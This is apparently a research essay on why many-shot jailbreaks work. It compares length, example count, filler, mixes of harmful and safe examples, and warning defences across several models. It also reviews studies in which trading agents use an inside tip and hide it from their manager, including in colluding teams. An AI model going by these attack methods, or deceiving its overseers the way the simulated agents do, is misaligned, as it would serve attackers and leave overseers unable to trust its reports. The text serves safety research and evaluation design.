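
In the 2024 experiment by Anil and colleagues, count and length rise together by construction. The longest prompts for harmful requests held 205 examples in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. If the length *T* is always about ℓ*n*, where ℓ is the length of one example, then

$$C\,n^{-\alpha} = C\,\ell^{\alpha}\,T^{-\alpha}$$

A power law in the count is therefore also a power law in the length, with the same exponent. Researchers had already found a power law in length for ordinary text, where the loss falls as the number of preceding tokens grows. Length could produce the NLL curve without any harmful content.

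Prompt length alone could not produce all of the behavior. It would not lead a model to insult someone who asks about Cantonese opera. If length merely confused a model, it would answer yes/no personality questions at random and show the unwanted trait about half the time, but the models came close to 100%. Length could more plausibly explain the results for harmful requests. A model can often already answer these, so anything that makes its refusals less reliable will raise the rate of harmful answers.

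Distance from an opening instruction could also have a smooth effect. In the simplified attention model that Anil and colleagues built, examples gradually displace the influence of whatever comes first. If the opening gets *w* times as much attention as one example, its share after *n* examples is

$$\frac{w}{n+w}$$

With a *w* of 10, the share falls to a half after 10 examples and to 7% after 128. As it falls, harmful replies should become more common if the instruction was to behave safely, and rarer if it was malicious.

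Position seems to matter. When Anil and colleagues put 20 examples of refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings at both the beginning and the end cut it to 2%, though they also differed from the refusals in content. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) moved the same safe example around a prompt with 32 harmful ones and found it protected Llama 3.1 8B best immediately before the reply. Still, the success rate in the 2024 experiment rose as examples were added even though the basic prompt was only a conversation, with no opening instruction whose influence could fade.

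Variety, at least when measured by broad subject, stops increasing too early to explain the curve. A random draw from four equally common subjects covers 2.7 of them on average after 4 examples, 3.6 after 8 and nearly all 4 after 16, while Claude 2.0's rates were still rising at 205 examples. Repeating the layout may teach a model to answer instead of refusing, but it can't teach the model which of two answers to give. In the personality tests that Bigelow and colleagues used, "yes" was the matching answer only half the time.

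Know-how is a more serious candidate. Suppose that a prompt works whenever at least one example is close enough to the final question for the model to adapt its answer. If each example has a probability *q* of being that close, the success rate is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

The next table compares this formula with Claude 2.0's rates on deceptive requests, with *q* set to 0.63% so that the last row matches.

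| Examples (n) | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 32 | 18.3% | 18.4% |
| 64 | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| 128 | 55.5% | 51.2% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 72.7% |

In this scenario, extra examples would add no push. Each would only add another independent chance of success. The formula is never off by more than 5 points from 32 examples upward, but at the start of the curve it predicts too many harmful replies in all four categories of request. The real curves start slowly and then speed up, which suggests that examples reinforce one another. Know-how also can't explain the insults, which require none, or why varied examples from other categories still raise the rate.

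### Filling the same length with different numbers of examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* provides the most direct test of length against count. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested six main models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B and 72B. They made three sets of harmful examples, with about 1,000, 250 and 64 tokens per example, so filling a prompt of about 128,000 tokens takes 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, respectively. Each prompt began with an instruction and ended with one of 50 harmful questions. The researchers repeated each run five times with the examples in a different order, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

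The table shows success rates for the two models whose rates rose sharply at full length. The malicious opening instruction told the model to take on an unrestricted role.

| Prompt length in tokens | Number of long, medium and short examples | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1, 4, 16 | 61%, 34%, 73% | 17%, 9%, 13% |
| 8,000 | 8, 32, 128 | 6%, 2%, 68% | 4%, 4%, 2% |
| 32,000 | 32, 128, 512 | 2%, 4%, 23% | 14%, 4%, 2% |
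| 64,000 | 64, 256, 1,024 | 3%, 4%, 31% | 22%, 7%, 4% |
| 128,000 | 128, 512, 2,048 | 88%, 85%, 80% | 92%, 87%, 64% |

In the last row, the number of examples varies by a factor of 16, and the prompts with the fewest examples have the highest success rates. With the number fixed at 128, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B is 88% for long examples, 4% for medium ones and 68% for short ones, so no curve that depends on *n* alone can fit all three results.

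Kim and colleagues concluded that length is the primary factor and that the density of examples affects only the point at which the rate starts to fall. The middle rows fit this conclusion less well. At 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 2% of requests after 32 medium examples and 68% after 128 short ones, so prompts of the same length can have very different effects.

Kim and colleagues also describe curves that peak early, at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, then decline, then rebound near the maximum length. With these three sets of examples, the large rebound appears in only two of the six models. At full length, the rate was never above 14% for Qwen 2.5 14B or above about 4% for the other three. But when all the examples concerned a single topic, Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 32% to 72% of requests at full length, depending on the topic. When all the examples concerned privacy violations,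 Llama 3.2 3B complied with 100% of requests after 256 examples, 52% after 512 and none after about 1,000.

### Harmless, repeated and meaningless filler

Kim and colleagues also filled prompts of the same lengths with other material. Some prompts contained harmless examples, which were ordinary questions with helpful answers, such as translations and arithmetic. Others repeated one example, used placeholder Latin ("lorem ipsum"), or contained essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The malicious instruction stayed the same throughout.

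| Content | Llama 3.1 70B, 4,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 0% | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 7% | 68% | 50% |
| Harmless examples | 57% | 33% | 71% |
| Placeholder questions and answers | 58% | 76% | 10% |
| One harmful example repeated | 22% | 79% | 4% |
| One harmless example repeated | 54% | 85% | 8% |
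| Essays | 86% | 15% | 68% |
| Placeholder prose | 48% | 95% | 18% |

Harmful examples are unnecessary under these conditions. In the shorter prompts for Llama 3.1 70B, every alternative worked better. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) likewise reports that even an entirely harmless long context can weaken safety behavior.

But length alone isn't sufficient either. In the full-length prompts, the rates range from 15% to 95% for Llama and from 4% to 87% for Qwen, depending on the content. Which content is effective also depends on the model, since essays are the weakest filler for Llama and among the strongest for Qwen. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Kim and colleagues tested with its safety filters off, complied with 31% of requests after 512 different harmful examples and with 1% after 512 repetitions of a single one. These differences are hard to reconcile with the claim that the examples'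 characteristics have little influence.

Harmless examples can do better, perhaps because harmful ones look like an attack. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaks. When Kim and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version before its instruction tuning, harmful examples raised the rate and harmless ones did not, as simple imitation would predict. After tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones. In a trained assistant, a harmful example may therefore both set a precedent for compliance and warn of a jailbreak attempt.

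### How far the length result goes

The malicious instruction accounts for much of the curves' odd shape. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary request to be a helpful chatbot, the early peaks vanished. With up to 256 medium-length examples, all six models complied with at most 10% of requests. At 512, the rate jumped to 92% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% for Llama 3.1 70B and 22% for Qwen 2.5 14B, and stayed below 5% for the other three. Under a more aggressive jailbreak instruction, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 28% of requests with no examples, 93% after two and none after 16 or more. An instruction that loses influence as the prompt grows would produce this kind of decline.

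The sample of questions is also small. With 50 questions, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The published standard deviations are often much smaller because they measure variation across orderings of the examples on the same questions. Kim and colleagues also kept only questions that several models refused when asked directly. The rates under the ordinary instruction therefore start near zero, and any change to the prompt that affects them can only raise them.

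The rebound comes in the last doubling, at the limit of what these models can process. The Qwen models needed an additional technique, YaRN, to handle prompts that long. Near its limit, a model may fail to refuse because it is no longer processing the prompt correctly, rather than because it is complying with the request. The judge might not distinguish these cases, because its instructions focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. Its 96% accuracy was measured on 500 question-and-answer samples from existing datasets, which may not resemble a failing model's replies to very long prompts.

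The choice of measure also matters. Anil and colleagues fitted their power laws to NLL, while Kim and colleagues mostly report success rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that NLL fell steadily while the success rate stayed near zero at most counts. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same gap between the two measures. But the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the ragged curves, because Claude 2.0's success rates rose fairly smoothly.

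### Mixing harmful and safe examples

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples and their share of the set in separate tests. They tested seven models that accept pictures and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on requests from 13 prohibited categories. They used GPT-5 as the judge and ran every test five times.

Their formula treats safe examples as counter-evidence. If a prompt has *k* examples and a share *r* of them are harmful, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

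$$L = L_0 + k\,\bigl[r\alpha - (1-r)\beta\bigr]$$

Here α is the evidence from a harmful example and β is the opposing evidence from a safe one. Adding examples makes a jailbreak more likely only if *r* is above β/(α + β). Below that value, adding examples makes the model safer, and at that value it has no effect.

In the main test of the share of harmful examples, the researchers kept the total at eight examples and made 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them harmful. The rates below are for image-based attacks. Comparing them with the rates from the test of number separates the effect of share from the effect of number.

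| Model | No examples | 2 harmful, 6 safe | 4 harmful | 4 harmful, 4 safe | 8 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 17% | 34% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 20% | 19% | 39% | 35% | 47% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24% | 23% | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 23% | 21% | 46% | 38% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26% | 27% | 49% | 41% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 33% | 51% | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 39% | 55% | 52% | 68% |

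Adding four safe examples to four harmful ones makes the prompt longer but lowers the rate in every model. The rate also falls for the text-based and mixed attacks, so it falls in all 21 comparisons. If a longer prompt were enough to raise the rate, it should have risen. Adding four more harmful examples instead of the safe ones raises it by 6 to 13 points.

The second and third columns are nearly the same, so the break-even share in these tests is close to 25%. A set of eight examples can have almost no net effect if six of them are safe. By the formula, one harmful example has about as much influence as three safe ones, so a half-harmful set of eight should add a third as much to the log-odds as a fully harmful set. The half-harmful set adds about half as much (46% to 61% across the seven models), so the weights aren't constant.

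Zhang and colleagues also fitted a single S-shaped curve that predicts the success rate from the number of harmful examples, their share, their variety and the strength of the attack. On configurations left out of the fit, its typical error was 3.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that both number and share help to predict the result within the range tested, but such a formula doesn't identify the mechanism.

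For more direct evidence of two modes, they grouped the internal states that different mixes of examples produced in Qwen3-VL-8B. Two groups described the states better than one, three or four. However, the groups could reflect the prompts' contents rather than two ways of behaving, since mostly harmful and mostly safe prompts would produce different internal states either way.

The experiment also differs greatly from a long text prompt. It used at most 12 examples, and the researchers had altered the final questions to make them more likely to get a model to comply. This is why even the strongest models complied with 16% to 20% of requests when there were no examples. Many of the published standard deviations for the mixed sets are identical to those for other conditions, so they are not reliable as error bars. The direction of the effect is the same in every model, which makes it more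 convincing than the exact size.

Much of the apparent conflict with the Llama and Qwen results probably comes from different definitions of "safe". For Zhang and colleagues, a safe example shows a response that a safe model would be more likely to give, such as a refusal, while for Kim and colleagues it is a helpful answer to an innocent question. A refusal is evidence that the assistant is cautious, but a correct translation is almost no evidence either way, because a reckless assistant is about as likely to give one. A long run of such answers may even suggest an assistant that answers everything.

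### Examples that resemble the final question

Even when all the examples are harmful, their number is not an accurate measure of dose, because their effect also depends on which category of harm they come from. In the separate HarmBench replication by part of Anil and colleagues' team, 128 examples drawn from all six of the benchmark's categories had a 31% success rate on Claude 2.0. The rate was higher when the examples came from the same category as the final question, especially when there were few of them.

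This comparison changes several things at once. HarmBench has too few requests per category to fill a long prompt, so the same-category prompts repeated some questions. They were less varied than the ordinary prompts and contained more relevant know-how. Since success went up, the benefit of closer examples must have outweighed any harm from repetition. The categories with the lowest success rates also had the fewest distinct requests, and so the fewest examples in a random draw. The team warned against reading those low rates as a sign that the model was robust in those areas.

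Variety can look like a dose for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues used eight harmful examples throughout but drew them from more and more categories. With image-based attacks on GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 31% with one category to 37% with two, 44% with four and 46% with eight. In five of the seven models, attacks with eight examples from a single category succeeded less often than attacks with four examples in the standard test, which draws on four categories.

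They interpret this as less overlap in the evidence. But using more categories also makes it more likely that one of them matches the final question. If the researchers chose the categories at random from the 13 in the test, the chance of a match would be 8% with one category, 15% with two, 31% with four and 62% with eight. Reporting success separately for questions with and without a matching category would show whether variety helps by itself.

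### Controls that separate the causes

Count, example length and total length can't all vary independently, because the total is the product of the other two. Suppose that each has its own effect on the log-odds of a harmful reply:

$$L = L_0 + a \ln n + b \ln \ell + c \ln T, \qquad T = n\ell$$

When an experiment keeps *T* fixed, as the comparison of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples does, the examples must get shorter as their number grows. The result depends only on *a* − *b*. The similar rates for Llama 3.1 70B at full length show that *a* and *b* are about equal there. Both could be zero, leaving total length as the only cause, or both could be large, with many short examples having the same effect as a few detailed ones.

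A second control varies the length of each example while keeping the count fixed, which measures *b* + *c*. Longer answers usually contain more know-how and more evidence about the persona, which is one reason Arora and colleagues included an efficiency coefficient in their law. Researchers can separate these effects by lengthening some examples with relevant detail and others with neutral padding.

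Even together, these two controls can't isolate *c*. Increasing the count with example length fixed measures *a* + *c*, and subtracting *b* + *c* from that gives *a* − *b* again. Neutral filler solves the problem by breaking the link between the quantities. With *m* tokens of filler, the total becomes

$$T = n\ell + m$$

Researchers can then change the total length while keeping the harmful examples the same. The filler's position also matters, because filler before the examples increases only their distance from an opening instruction, while filler after them increases only their distance from the final question.

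Finding neutral filler is difficult. Refusals are counterexamples to the behavior, helpful answers may encourage compliance, and meaningless text may disrupt the model. None of the fillers that Kim and colleagues tried was neutral for Llama 3.1 70B under the malicious instruction. It makes sense to first test the filler without harmful examples and check that the success rate stays flat as the prompt gets longer. If no filler passes, using several kinds would at least show how much the result depends on the filler.

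The remaining control fixes both the total length and the total number of examples, and replaces safe examples with harmful ones a few at a time. Its result may depend on the length chosen. In the tests on Llama 3.1 70B at 4,000 tokens, going from no harmful examples to half and then to all lowered the success rate from 57% to 7% and then to 0%. At 128,000 tokens, the same changes raised it from 33% to 68% and then to 85%. An experiment at only one of these lengths would have found a strong effect of the harmful share, and could have led readers to assume wrongly that the effect had the same direction at the other length.

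A fuller design would therefore use a grid, for example 0, 8, 32 and 128 harmful examples of equal length at totals of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, with filler taking up the rest of each prompt. If the curve against *n* has the same shape at both totals, the harmful examples cause it. If it flattens once the total is fixed, the original curve was mainly an effect of length.

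## Whether more examples mean more pressure

Suppose researchers have ruled out length, variety and know-how as causes, and harmful examples still raise the rate of misbehavior. The examples may be putting the model under pressure, so that it misbehaves more even though its understanding of its job hasn't changed. Or they may be changing what the model takes its job to be. Misbehavior would rise with the number of examples in either case, so a rising curve doesn't show which explanation is right.

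### Two ways for a rate to rise

Suppose that a model could treat a prompt as any of several tasks, *t*. If *B* is the unwanted behavior, its rate after *n* examples is

$$P(B \mid n) = \sum_t P(t \mid n)\,P(B \mid t, n)$$

$P(t \mid n)$ is the weight that the model in effect gives to a task, and $P(B \mid t, n)$ is how often it misbehaves when that is the task. Task inference changes the weights. Pressure leaves the weights alone and raises the rate of misbehavior within a task, by giving the model more reason to misbehave, such as something to gain or a threat to avoid. (The rate within a task can also rise without any pressure, for instance if a very long prompt makes refusals unreliable.)

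The next table uses invented numbers and only two tasks, answering as an ordinary assistant and continuing the transcript in the same manner.

| Situation | Weight on continuing the transcript | Misbehavior as an ordinary assistant | Misbehavior when continuing the transcript | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2% | 1% | 95% | 3% |
| Many examples, task inference | 60% | 1% | 95% | 57% |
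| Many examples, pressure | 2% | 56% | 95% | 57% |

The last two rows have the same overall rate but need different remedies. In the second row, the model behaves as well as ever when it treats itself as an ordinary assistant, so stating the task more clearly might be enough. In the third row, the model breaks the rules even when it identifies the task correctly.

"Reason" here means a feature of the situation, not a feeling. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) defines pressure as a tension that grows when an agent has fewer workable options and failure has worse consequences, and denies that this tension corresponds to any psychological state. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure that an experimenter writes into the prompt, such as a fictional emergency, from pressure that builds as an agent works.

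### A trading agent and a rude assistant

The best-known pressure experiment is a simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, published in 2023 as *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 plays an investment manager at a fictional firm. After bad results, its own manager demands better ones. It then gets an inside tip about a merger, which it can trade on, and later has to report the trade. The prompt never tells it to lie. Shkolnikov (2026) recounts in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the model used the tip and then avoided disclosing it.

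Bad results and a demanding manager fit the definition of pressure well because they make the illegal trade more attractive without changing the job.

However, a failing firm, an impatient boss and a secret tip could also open a story about insider trading, and a model that continues the story will have its character trade and cover it up. Shkolnikov objects that the experiment can't show that the model originated any intent to deceive, because the prompt supplies both the role and the objective. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider such fictional scenarios ambiguous because the model may be trying to deceive someone, or it may take the prompt as an instruction to play a deceptive character.

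In the insult test by Anil and colleagues, a prompt can contain 200 rude replies but no goal, deadline, threat or reward. The model gains nothing by insulting, for example, a user who wants to buy a guitar. By the definition above, the pressure is zero at every example count, yet about 8 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult most users.

So adding examples can transform a model's behavior without any pressure. Pressure may still play a part when the final question asks for help with a crime, but showing that it does requires more evidence than a curve that rises with the number of examples.

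A defender could answer that precedent is itself a kind of pressure, because a model that seems to have insulted 200 people already may tend to stay consistent. But precedent works this way only if the model treats the earlier replies as its own, which already involves concluding that its role is that of an assistant that insults people. Attributing the same replies to a different assistant would test this. The format test that swapped the user and assistant labels comes close, but it is hard to interpret because the model soon seems to infer which label stands for which speaker.

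### The argument that count isolates pressure

Reading the example count as a dose of pressure depends on a short argument:

1. Each added example pushes the model toward the unwanted behavior and changes nothing else that matters.
2. The model understands its task in the same way at every count.
3. The rate at a given count therefore measures how well the model resists that much push.

In tests that varied the length, variety and subject of the examples, the same number of examples didn't always produce the same amount of pressure, which is evidence against the first premise.

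The conclusion could be wrong even if both premises hold. A rate depends on both how hard the examples push and how much the model resists, and the same examples may push some models harder than others. Anil and colleagues found that larger models often learned faster from examples, including harmless ones. A model that is better at picking up patterns could therefore look less resistant without having weaker safeguards.

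The second premise carries most of the weight, and survey researchers have studied a close relative of it.

### Information equivalence

In many survey experiments, people read about an imaginary situation in which the researchers vary one detail. The main example in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) is a study of whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. Half the readers learn that a country developing nuclear weapons is a democracy, and the other half that it isn't. But readers who see the word "democracy" may also picture a richer country, a European one or an American ally. Any of these could make them less willing to attack.

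Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition information equivalence. It holds if changing the text leaves every respondent's other beliefs alone:

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

*Z* is the version of the text, and *B* is readers' beliefs about everything the researchers did not mean to change. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike before they read, but it doesn't guarantee that *B* stays the same in both groups, because the text itself then changes what they believe. In the team's literature review, only 14% of the scenario-based experiments were reported in a way that showed any awareness of the problem.

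To check the condition, the team ran placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none. They surveyed 3,080 Americans in 2015 and asked about ten background features of the imaginary country, including its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. They asked about the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat the features as results of democracy. In the basic version of the experiment, the two groups' answers differed on all ten features.

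In a many-shot experiment, *Z* is the number of examples and *B* includes whatever the model infers about its task. The count isolates pressure only if a model infers the same task from 8 harmful examples as from 128. There is little reason to expect that, since on the Bayesian account each example is evidence about the task. The number of examples is also informative. One harmful answer might be a lapse, but 128 in a row almost never occur in ordinary use of a chat assistant and look more like a test, a dataset or a piece of fiction.

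A violation invalidates the inference, so the original conclusion needs other support, but the conclusion may still be right. When Dafoe and colleagues used a design that removed most of the imbalance, they still found less support for attacking a democracy.

### Stakes and roles in the trading scenario

Pressure written in words has the same weakness. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the trading simulation on seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tested five conditions that they class as pressure, including a threat to the firm's survival and a high or low risk of getting caught. They combined each condition with four system prompts, which they call ethical, neutral, profit-maximizing and ruthless. Each model made 100 attempts in every combination, and another model judged the results.

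When a model worked alone, the system prompt seems to have mattered more than the threat. Models traded on the tip, hid this in their report and kept hiding it under questioning in 31% of all runs. The rate was 36% under the existential threat, which implies an average of about 30% in the other four conditions. It was 60% under the ruthless prompt, compared with about 21% for the other three prompts.

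Telling a model what kind of agent it is may change its conduct more than giving it reasons does. But the ruthless prompt also stresses the objective above all competing concerns, so it adds pressure as well as assigning a role. And the threat had a much larger effect on teams of three agents, which traded on the tip in 96% of runs under existential threat and in about 61% otherwise. Even with the ethical prompt, threatened teams kept up a deception in 80% of runs. This is the strongest evidence here that stakes can overcome a clearly stated standard of conduct, although a team's discussion also adds text that could change how each member interprets the situation.

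Shkolnikov varied the scenario in finer detail, using Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. After the trade, the manager asks whether the agent had received private information beforehand, and Shkolnikov compared the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" before it answered. In one comparison, Shkolnikov told the models either that the manager knew nothing about the source of the trade or that she had already seen the tip. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen.

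This resembles a test Smith and colleagues describe for animals. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to believe something, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. The two models responded to what the manager knew, so their concealment was not just a fixed habit, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. For Gemma, the effect was 59 points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones. For Qwen, it was 25 and 1.

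Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave the model a motive to hide the tip with one that added a method for hiding it, presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the method raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Harmful examples are more like the method than the motive, since they show a model what to do without giving it a reason. The parallel is loose because the method was given as an instruction, while examples only demonstrate. Still, the result suggests that a model can respond strongly to being shown a course of action even when its incentives stay the same.

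The experiment also shows how an attempt to vary stakes can fail. A profit-maximizing persona made both models favor concealment more, even when concealment would forfeit the profit. Separate checks showed that the models had not reliably registered the payoffs in those conditions, so the result does not establish that the role, rather than the profit motive, caused the shift. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory.

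Some researchers have tried to grade pressure directly. *PropensityBench* (2025) divides kinds of pressure, such as time and money, into components, each with 11 levels of intensity from no pressure to catastrophe. It also ranks the senders of pressure messages on seven levels of authority, from automated notifications to executives and board members. These scales make an experiment repeatable, but the levels are still differences in wording, and their numbers show only their order, not how much more pressure one level applies than another.

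The order may not predict the response, either. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm with Llama 3.3 70B in every role. A founder applied pressure at one of five levels, and a manager divided 2.0 units of capital between two traders. The average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.54 at level 0 to 0.56, 0.71 and 1.09 at levels 1 to 3, then fell to 0.74 at level 4, where the founder threatened to take capital from the weaker trader every round. The researchers say they do not claim a dose-response relationship.

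Pressure that builds up over a task might be easier to count. An experimenter could vary the number of failed trades before the tip arrives. The failures would be similar events that each raise the stakes without demonstrating the misconduct. A long run of them might also suggest a hopeless market or a test, but failed trades would still be a more natural dose of pressure than examples of rude replies.

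### Examples on the wrong topic

In the 2024 experiment, Anil and colleagues kept the final requests on deception and changed the subject of the examples. The jailbreak failed when every example came from the discrimination category, but when the examples came from all three categories other than deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception.

If each harmful example added the same pressure, the two sets should have had similar effects at the same count. On the task-inference reading, the effects differ because the sets support different conclusions about the assistant. An assistant with prejudiced views would produce a long run of prejudiced answers, but it would not necessarily help with fraud. Answers that cover violence, discrimination and illegal goods are better explained by an assistant that answers every request, including requests for help with deception.

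The pressure account can be adjusted to fit. A model may have several separate restraints, with each kind of example weakening only one of them or a few related ones. Varied examples would then weaken the restraint on deception because one of their categories is closely related to it. This is still a pressure account, but a single count of examples could no longer serve as the dose, because each restraint would need its own count.

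A difference in format may also explain this result. In the paper's sample answers, the one on discrimination is an argument in continuous prose, while those from the other categories are numbered steps. If these samples are typical, the discrimination set differs in format as well as subject. Requests for help with deception often call for steps, and a prompt with no examples of step-by-step help may not teach the model to provide it. Rewriting both sets in the same format would test this.

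Deception was also a favorable case for varied examples. When the team repeated the test with each category in turn as the target, leaving the target out of the examples weakened the jailbreak for most categories. Its success rate still rose steadily with the number of examples. So a general conclusion about the assistant seems to carry over between topics, but something more specific gets lost.

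### A warning against 205 examples

The warning cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, while 20 refusals cut it only to 54%. The warning has about 60 words before the 205 harmful examples and 11 more after the final question. It tells the model that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that the model may refuse.

The paper's main text describes this as a test on deceptive requests, but according to an appendix, its 256 questions came from all four harm categories. The 61% baseline suggests that the appendix is right, because it is closer to the average rate across the four categories without any defense (59% at 205 examples) than to the rate for deception alone (73%).

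With no warning, the four categories averaged 2% at 16 examples, so the warning of about 70 words lowered the rate as much as removing about 190 of the 205 examples would have.

The task-inference account explains this easily. The examples suggest that the assistant's job is to answer everything. The warning offers another explanation for them, that someone is trying to trick the model, so they become weak evidence of how it should behave. Twenty refusals only add counterevidence, and the 205 harmful answers outnumber them ten to one.

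But besides describing the situation, the warning reminds the model of its principles and permits it to refuse, which gives it a reason not to comply. On the pressure account, this is a strong push in the opposite direction. Part of the warning also came at the end of the prompt, while the refusals came only at the beginning. The experiment therefore changed the explanation, the instruction and the position all at once.

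The comparison with the refusals is also less precise than it looks. With 256 questions, a fall from 61% to 54% is within the margin of error for two independent samples. Using the same questions throughout narrows that margin, but the refusals may still have had almost no effect. The warning's effect is far too large to be due to chance.

A follow-up could test two versions of the warning, matched in length and placement. One would say that a third party had assembled the earlier exchanges, without mentioning principles or refusal. The other would say only that the model may refuse. If the first version removed most of the effect, pressure could account for at most a small part of it.

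### Recognizing a task and learning one

Research on ordinary in-context learning makes a similar-sounding distinction. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that giving examples the wrong labels barely hurt a model's accuracy. If a prompt shows film reviews randomly marked "positive" or "negative", the model may still classify the next review correctly. It seems to use the examples to recognize a familiar task, then rely on what it already knows.

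Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated this ability from learning something new. They tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. In the first, the labels were correct. In the second, they were random, so only recognition could help. In the third, arbitrary symbols such as numbers consistently replaced the labels and the prompt didn't describe the task, so the model had to learn which symbol meant what.

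With random labels, accuracy was well above chance after 8 examples and stayed about the same up to 32. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy kept rising as examples were added, but only in large models. The largest models did better with arbitrary symbols than with random labels once they had more than 16 examples.

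Many-shot experiments seem to count against task inference. If the examples in a harmful prompt only helped a model recognize a familiar role, the curve should flatten after a handful of them. The insult curve rises steeply at the start, but Claude 2.0's rates on harmful requests were still climbing at 205 examples. Wakayama and Suzuki's theory supports the same conclusion. In the idealized setting they analyze, the error that remains after a few examples depends only on how hard the actual task is.

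The comparison is imperfect because Pan and colleagues used models without instruction training, which had no competing role to give up. A chat model starts out strongly inclined toward the safe assistant role, so it may need far more evidence to recognize another one. A slow curve could then reflect slow recognition of the new role.

"Recognition" in this research is also narrower than task inference. Pan and colleagues define it as what a model can work out from the inputs and the labels separately, ignoring which label goes with which input. In the personality tests that Bigelow and colleagues used, half of the answers that match the persona are "yes", so shuffling the answers would erase the persona. A model has to use the pairs to find the persona, even though it may already know that persona from pretraining. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they call learning may be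 an advanced form of recognition.

More importantly, a model that recognizes or learns a task is working out what the task is, not responding to stakes. Evidence that large models learn new tasks from long prompts shows that the model's understanding of the task keeps changing as examples accumulate, which contradicts the second premise of the pressure argument.

The random-label method could still be useful here. Researchers could pair each harmful request with a compliant answer to a different harmful request. The prompt would keep its subject matter, tone and compliance, but no answer would fit its question. If the success rate barely changed, the general impression of a compliant assistant would be enough to produce it. If the rate collapsed, the examples would need to show requests being fulfilled. However, mismatched answers might suggest a broken assistant instead of a compliant one.

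### Robustness without motive

The best reply to these objections is to drop the claim that more examples mean more pressure and treat the count as a measure of robustness, meaning how much misleading context a model can take before its behavior changes. A safe model should refuse to help with a serious crime whatever the transcript suggests about its role. If 128 examples lead it to conclude that its job is to answer everything, it has made a dangerous mistake, and the victim is no better off because the model misunderstood its task. When Anil and colleagues use their curves to judge defenses, they need only this measure of robustness.

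The reply succeeds for harmful help, because the model should refuse it whatever the task is, so giving it is a failure under either account. Insults are a harder case because some tasks call for rudeness, such as writing a comic roast or lines for an unpleasant character in a play. A model that adapts its manner to 200 rude examples may be doing roughly what a user with such a prompt would want, and a model that never adapted would be less useful. A robustness score makes sense only where the right conduct is the same for every task the model might infer.

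The reply also implies that a model's score for resisting misleading examples is weak evidence of how it will act when it has correctly understood its job and honesty has a downside. The trading agent, for instance, misbehaves without any examples. Teaching a model to recognize long runs of harmful examples could help it resist them but might not improve its conduct under real stakes, so a developer who wants to know about both has to measure them separately.

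### A factorial design

An experiment could separate the accounts by independently varying the number of examples, the stakes, and whether the prompt states the task. Two existing experiments come close to parts of this proposed design. Onyame and colleagues crossed pressure conditions with system prompts, and Shkolnikov varied the persona, the payoff and the manager's knowledge, but neither varied the number of examples.

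The trading scenario would suit this because it can be run with or without stakes. The examples would be earlier exchanges in which an assistant hides the source of a trade. In the high-stakes version, the firm closes unless results improve. In the other version, nothing depends on the outcome. The task statement would give the model the job of managing the portfolio and reporting each trade to the manager. It should describe the job without praising honesty or forbidding concealment, because doing either would repeat the ambiguity of the warning.

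The next table uses invented numbers to show the rate of concealment that each account predicts. In the pressure account, the log-odds of concealment start at −5, high stakes add 2 and 128 examples add 4. In the task-inference account, 128 examples put a 28% weight on imitating the earlier assistant, which conceals 95% of the time regardless of the stakes. A clear statement of the task reduces that weight to zero.

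| Examples | Stakes | Task stated | If examples add pressure | If examples change the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 1% | 1% |
| 0 | High | No | 5% | 5% |
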